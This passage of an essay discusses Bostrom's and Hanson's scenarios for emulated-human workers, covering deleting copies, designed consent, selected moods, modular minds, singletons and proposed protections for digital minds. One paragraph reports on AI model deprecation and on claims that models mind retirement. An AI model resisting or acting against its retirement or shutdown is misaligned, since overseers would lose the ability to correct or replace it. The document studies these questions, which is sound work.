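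These cases also show that the comparison with the partygoer fits few of Bostrom's reasons for ending copies. It fits when an employer wants to avoid paying for a worker's night of sleep, because someone very like that worker wakes up the next morning. It doesn't fit when demand falls, because there may be nobody who wakes up, or when a template from another clan wins the job, because the person who wakes up is a stranger.

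### Aware, but for how long?

Ronald Bailey objected to Hanson's picture in "Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World," his review of *The Age of Em* for *Reason*. He wrote that each spur would be a fully aware emulation of a human brain with its own identity. He expected conflict over ending spurs, but conceded that a spur with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to rebel.

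Hanson's book had already offered a kind of answer. He wrote that erasing the last copy of valuable software may be an enormous loss, while erasing a typical copy is a very small one, and that when life is cheap, death can be a small loss too. He suggested that emulations might mock humans for "their squeamishness regarding em death". Reason quotes the software comparison and responds, "Really?"

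In Hanson's defence, an original might say, "I share all but an hour of my memories with the spur who ends tonight." That explains why the original loses little, and a program's owner loses little for the same reason when one copy is deleted. But neither the shared memories nor the software comparison can show that the spur loses little, since a word processor has nothing to lose and the spur may. Bailey's point is not decisive by itself, though, because the partygoer was fully aware at the party and nobody thinks she died when she forgot it. To show that deleting the spur is a death, Bailey also needs to claim that the spur is a separate person from her original, or that she loses a future the original will not live for her.

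Bradley and Saad make a related charge using an imaginary emulation, Emma, whose makers roll her back to earlier states instead of letting her sleep and delete many other copies. They argue that common-sense morality treats destroying a person as a serious wrong without a special excuse, such as self-defence. They allow that a person may survive some kinds of memory erasure, so their charge is stronger against deletion than against the nightly reset.

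AI developers already have to choose between stopping a model and erasing it. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly in case retirement affects the models' welfare. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, objects that keeping the weights of an extremely dangerous model might be reckless, since someone could steal them. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that newer Claude models mind retirement much less than older ones, but suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

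### What a calm worker tells us

The same suspicion applies to Bostrom's cheerful worker. His calm about being deleted that evening may not be evidence that deletion doesn't harm him.

It would be some evidence if he came from a random sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of emulated people would be calm if ending harmed them, and 60 percent if it didn't. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{harm}\mid\text{calm})}{P(\text{no harm}\mid\text{calm})}=\frac{P(\text{calm}\mid\text{harm})}{P(\text{calm}\mid\text{no harm})}\times\frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{no harm})}$$

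and meeting a calm worker would cut the odds of harm to a third of what they were. But employers copy only calm people. Every worker you meet is then calm whether or not ending harms him, both percentages become 100, and the odds don't move. A billion calm workers are no better evidence than one. Bradley and Saad likewise give little weight to Emma's cheerful reports about her work, because her makers shaped the attitudes behind them.

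A worker's calm about being deleted could still matter if deletion harms someone only by frustrating a wish to go on living. A worker without that wish would then not be harmed, and employers who select for calm would remove the harm. Whether they may shape a worker's wishes this way is again the problem of designed consent. On the deprivation view, selecting for calm removes the worker's fear but not the harm of deletion.

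Better evidence would come from people nobody had selected. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. Teletransportation is an easier case than the nightly reset, because the traveller's replacement carries on from the moment of the scan, while the worker's replacement starts again from that morning.

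## Would the workers be happy, and could competition be restrained?

A worker with no money and one day to live might still enjoy the day. In the next part of the chapter, *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom (2014) considers whether a typical emulation would. He warns readers not to answer by imagining themselves in its place. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but investors would not choose to copy most people.

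Bostrom thinks the happiness of humans at work is somewhat more relevant, though the surveys he cites cover people's lives in general. Most people worldwide call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers ask how often people have recently had good and bad feelings, the net score is about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. People in richer countries are modestly happier.

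Bostrom puts little weight on these figures. Emulations might work much harder than we do, but without illness, hunger or aches. More importantly, an owner could change a worker's hedonic tone (how pleasant or unpleasant her experience is) with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, without changing the rest of her life. Her circumstances are therefore a poor guide to her mood. The owner would choose the mood that brings the best return on his investment, so the workers' happiness would depend on which moods are most productive in each job.

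A very small difference in productivity could then determine how workers feel. Suppose, with invented numbers, a customer service agent answers 1,000 calls a day when cheerful and 1,010 when anxious. A firm with cheerful agents pays 1 percent more per call, and if profit margins are close to zero, it loses its customers. Every agent in the industry ends up anxious. If agents answered more calls when cheerful, they would all end up cheerful instead.

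Human history offers some reason for optimism. If people have been at least moderately happy in most times, places and jobs, moderate happiness may be useful, and employers would then keep it. Bostrom replies that a temperament that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit edited minds in virtual offices. He also suggests that cheerfulness may have spread because it signaled good health and good friends, which would make humans more cheerful than their work requires. Employers who can test workers in simulations wouldn't need that signal, so they may have little reason to keep the extra cheerfulness.

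Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that evolution may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can destroy an animal's chance of having any more offspring, while no single meal improves its prospects nearly as much. Engineers could build minds without this imbalance, but a profit-seeking owner would pay for that only if it raised output.

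Bostrom describes how bad things could get if joy turned out to be wasteful and the best workers were sullen or anxious. He imagines running on a steep treadmill with a pounding heart and aching muscles. The timer shows more than 49 years until the next break, which is also the runner's death. His typical worker lasts only a day, but if a fresh copy takes over the treadmill every morning for 49 years, the total pain is just as large.

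In his hopeful case, the most productive mood is "joyful eagerness". The workers never get ill or injured, and they work in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon, because virtual scenery is cheap. He calls this world "quite paradisiacal". He doesn't predict either case, and says only that we can't rule out the treadmill.

Bostrom writes in note 22 to the chapter that an outcome in which every worker is constantly content might still be "deeply morally objectionable" on other grounds, although moral theories disagree about which grounds. For example, Bales's objection to creating willing servants applies even if the servants are happy, and so does the deprivation view of death.

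### Minds in pieces

The workers might not stay human enough for these questions to apply. Bostrom expects the era of emulations to be brief because a better way of running them would make workers in every occupation cheaper, which is worth even more than a better template. Investors would put millions or even trillions of copies of the best researchers to work on the technology, some at very high speed, and these researchers would soon design artificial minds that outperform emulations. Hanson expects the era to last longer relative to the pace of its economy, but his rough extrapolation from earlier eras still gives it only a year or two, which a worker running a thousand times faster than a human would experience as one or two thousand years.

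Bostrom described in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) how competition might split minds into separate parts, and he repeats the scenario in *Superintelligence*. Researchers learn to isolate parts of an emulation and connect them to parts of others. Parts that follow a common standard are easier to connect, so they earn more, which pushes others to follow it. An emulation then rents a maths module instead of doing its own arithmetic. Later it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to run its personal life. Some emulations prefer to do their own thinking, but they cost more to employ and eventually lose out.

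At the end of this process there may be no minds like ours, only modules and large networks of modules. Bostrom points out that we don't usually think a company feels anything beyond what its employees feel, and we close companies without remorse. If the networks are like companies in this respect, the result could be what he calls "a Disneyland without children", an immensely rich economy that contains nobody who benefits from it.

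Bostrom concedes that the process might never start. A maths module may work only with the language module it developed alongside. If so, roughly human-like minds would remain the most efficient. Hanson thinks brains are so complex that emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity, and more likely to lose some of their inclination toward art, sex or parenting. That resembles another scenario in Bostrom's 2004 paper, in which workers stay conscious but give up humour, love and games because these no longer give them an advantage. For example, young animals play partly to learn skills that a copied adult would already have.

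It is also unclear whether efficiency would eliminate consciousness. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions about such minds, says that designs that produce consciousness may have little or no commercial value. But it reports that some influential AI researchers are trying to make systems more capable by giving them a global workspace, a shared channel through which specialised processes exchange information. According to some theories, such a workspace is what makes a brain conscious. If those theories are right and the researchers succeed, competition would favour conscious workers.

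### Asking the residents

Hanson thinks people condemn the world of emulations too quickly. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reprints, he compares these critics to parents who want to disown a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. He thinks such parents should first study how the child lives and consider whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is really one of their core values. Foragers despised the ways of farmers, as farmers later did those of industry. Hanson asks his readers to find out what emulations would enjoy, what they would be proud of and what they would criticise about us. If readers still want to disown them, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

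Bostrom argues that emulations on subsistence wages need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or exhaustion. They might work twelve hours of each subjective day and spend their leisure in spectacularly beautiful virtual places. Since nearly everyone would be poor, poverty would not carry the low status it does now. He also argues that productive people tend to be happier, so an economy that copies the most productive people would copy happy ones. Most emulations would then find their lives worth living. But he expects fiercer competition to bring more punishment at work.

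Hanson adds that subsistence wages were normal for most of history, but Caplan was not persuaded in his Econlib review. He imagined telling middle-class American parents that their child would earn a subsistence wage, but that this was no big deal because almost everyone in history had done the same. He thought they would feel even worse. He also thought Hanson greatly overstated the emulations' quality of life, even on Hanson's own terms.

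A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* doubted that the comforts would last, arguing that if fine surroundings distract workers at all, emulations who care about their surroundings will lose their jobs to those who don't. Another commenter replied that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That seems right about scenery, which takes few resources. Leisure is more vulnerable, because a worker at rest still takes up hardware.

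Suppose most emulations say that their lives are worth living. If employers selected them for good moods, they really are in good moods, and if welfare depends on how life feels, this happiness counts in full whatever the employer's motive. But employers can also select workers who hold the opinion without being in a good mood. An exhausted worker who insists that her life is wonderful is easier to manage than one who complains. If employers copy only the workers who insist, we learn as little about their welfare from their answers as we did from the calm of Bostrom's worker.

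Memory makes their answers even harder to interpret. The review of *The Age of Em* on the blog Slate Star Codex gives the example of an emulation who goes on holiday every day. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and works cheerfully. If asked, she would honestly describe her life as mostly leisure, but 1,000 of every 1,001 days that she and her copies live through are working days.

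Knowing what the workers feel from hour to hour would be more informative. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that digital minds should spend an overwhelming share of their subjective time above the "zero point" that separates good experience from bad, and none of it far below. They also advise against making minds that will probably lead miserable lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist. Hanson's residents could therefore endorse their world and still have lives that fall short of these standards.

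### Why a free market might not protect good lives

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom calls minds "eudaemonic" if they are conscious and pursue things like art, friendship and play for their own sake. He distinguishes two senses in which they could lose out to more efficient competitors. They might lose their resources and die out, or their numbers might not fall but their share of the world's population and wealth would shrink toward zero.

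Bostrom considers even the milder result a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. That judgment depends on how much it matters that those lives never begin. The surviving minds might be as well off as before, so someone who cares only about them would consider the result much less bad.

A believer in free markets could reply that people who value eudaemonic lives will pay for them. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt:

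- Property rights may fail. Powerful competitors could rob eudaemonic minds or get governments to pass laws against their interests, and property law doesn't yet cover most of space.
- Values may change. If some eudaemonic minds, or their descendants, occasionally turn into pure competitors, then at least as many must change back or the type will disappear.
- A million people may all want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that a single contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

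Bostrom also doesn't think anyone could prevent the competitors from arising, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure to have more copies of themselves.

Bostrom proposes that governments tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. He prefers this to a ban, which would deprive everyone of outsourcing's benefits, because firms would still use modules where they help most. In the call centre example, a subsidy of slightly over 1 percent of running costs would make cheerful agents the cheaper choice. The government would have to check that the agents really were cheerful, or firms would collect the subsidy for anxious agents who say they are happy.

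### Does it take a singleton?

A country that did this on its own would grow more slowly than a ruthless rival. Selection would then operate between countries instead of between workers, and Bostrom concludes that the kinder countries would end up marginal, extinct or forced to give up their policies. Some might give them up in advance, foreseeing this. Only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could sustain such policies.

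The strength of this argument depends on what the policies cost. Hanson expects the emulation economy to double in less than a month. Suppose that two countries start at the same size, the ruthless one doubles every month, and kindness lowers the other's growth rate by a fraction $s$. After $t$ months the kinder country's size relative to its rival is

$$R = 2^{-st}$$

If treating workers kindly lowers a country's growth rate by a tenth, the country will be about a fifth of its rival's size after two years, which is as long as Hanson expects the era to last. If it lowers the rate by a hundredth, the country will still be about 85 percent of its rival's size. Protections that slow growth this little might therefore survive for a while without a singleton, although the gap would keep growing in whatever era came next.

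Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a stable alliance and even a shared moral code that enforces itself, so it need not be a dictatorship. But he warns that creating one could increase the risk of an oppressive regime that is global and permanent. He leaves open whether anyone should promote a singleton now. In *Superintelligence*, he considers whether rival powers could form one through a treaty that guaranteed a standard of living, controlled population in some way and set rules against abusing emulations (p. 180). The powers would need a way to detect cheating, and any agency strong enough to punish it would in effect be a singleton.

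Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could limit copying, but he thinks the strong surveillance it would require is hard to manage. Because emulations could double their numbers in minutes, inspectors who missed one data centre might miss a large population.

Some commenters on *Superintelligence 18* looked for a rule that would need less policing. One proposed that the law treat all copies of a person as one citizen, with a fixed number of votes and a fixed basic income. A family of copies could grow to any size but would have to support its own members. Another commenter objected that something must stop the more competitive families from taking what the others have. The proposer assumed a monopoly of power to enforce the law, and the reply pointed out that this reintroduces the singleton.

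The rule would also leave most emulations poor. If nine families have ten members each and a tenth family with the same income has a million, nearly everyone belongs to the family with the least income per person.

In 2014, Bostrom suggested two smaller safeguards. The first is for "somebody or something" to be able to intervene when events turn toward dystopia. The intervener would have to be strong enough to overrule the competing powers, so this may also require something like a singleton. The second is an "escape hatch" that would let minds choose death if life became permanently worse than not existing. Hanson expects that emulations will usually have a right to suicide. But if a worker ends her life, her employer can start another copy from the same saved state. The right would protect her much better if it also let her forbid further copies.

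### Rules for copying and consent

Shulman and Bostrom discuss the rules in more detail in later papers. In their 2020 paper, they imagine that people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Societies would then surely restrict reproduction, since otherwise a few people could bankrupt any welfare system. Prospective parents might have to post a bond that covers the child's needs, or get a permit under a quota. They argue that if we would accept such rules for humans with this ability, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds. They also suggest that someone who makes copies of herself might have to share her vote with them, so that nobody could win elections by copying.

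A bond could do a lot to discourage casual death if it had to cover enough of the worker's life. If a worker costs 1,000 a year to run, a bond for one day is less than 3, but a bond for fifty years is 50,000, which no employer would set aside for a single day's work. Shulman and Bostrom don't propose this, though they do say that a mind that could live long but will otherwise die young may have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend its life.

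Their paper also discusses whether it is acceptable to design minds that will support the rights and property of existing humans. Many people would object to a parent who edited an embryo to instil particular loyalties. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences with digital minds. A programmer has to choose some preferences because there is no natural default, and a digital mind can lack the buried desires that might make an engineered human miserable. Neither difference applies to editing an emulation, because the original person's character is an obvious default and her buried desires come with the copy.

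By 2023, the two authors held that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if the AI is able to give it. But they didn't consider consent reliable protection when someone has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". This description fits Bostrom's voluntary slaves very closely. The authors didn't object to designing motives in general, and they thought AI creators had a duty to consider the welfare of minds that have moral status.

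To enforce such duties, Bostrom and Shulman accept the surveillance that worries Hanson. They want society to be able to monitor any hardware that could house a digital mind, because someone could create, imprison and torture one inside a private computer. To protect privacy, they suggest using digital inspectors who see everything, report only crimes and discard their memories of the inspection. If the inspectors are minds with moral status, this remedy relies on the same kind of forgetting that makes the workers' treatment controversial.

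They also recommend that developers store the final state of the most advanced current AIs whenever a run ends, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1 percent of the running budget on this. Applied to emulations, this would turn many deletions into pauses, and would cost 1,000 a year for a firm that spends a million on running its workers. The recommendation goes further than Anthropic's promise to keep model weights, which doesn't cover the state of each run.

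Both papers propose a compromise between humans and digital minds that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can. If these minds received 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent, someone who cares only about total welfare would get 99.99 percent of what they want. Humans might still get over 90 percent of what they want, because the economy would be so large. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that the 2020 paper defines such minds by their individual efficiency but counts fast reproduction as a way to qualify, even though reproduction increases only the group's claims. This distinction matters for emulation workers, whose strongest claim comes from their numbers. If nothing limited copying, even 99.99 percent of the world's resources would leave them at subsistence.

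*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the 2023 list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if it adapted the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to minds it doesn't fit. The objection about anthropomorphism is weaker for emulations, which start out with human minds. One of the list's authors replied in the comments that the list was a working outline from an abandoned book, not optimised for policymakers or anyone else.

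According to the list, calls for government regulation would be premature, and the most ethically concerned companies and countries should seek multilateral action rather than adopt rules too burdensome for them to remain competitive.
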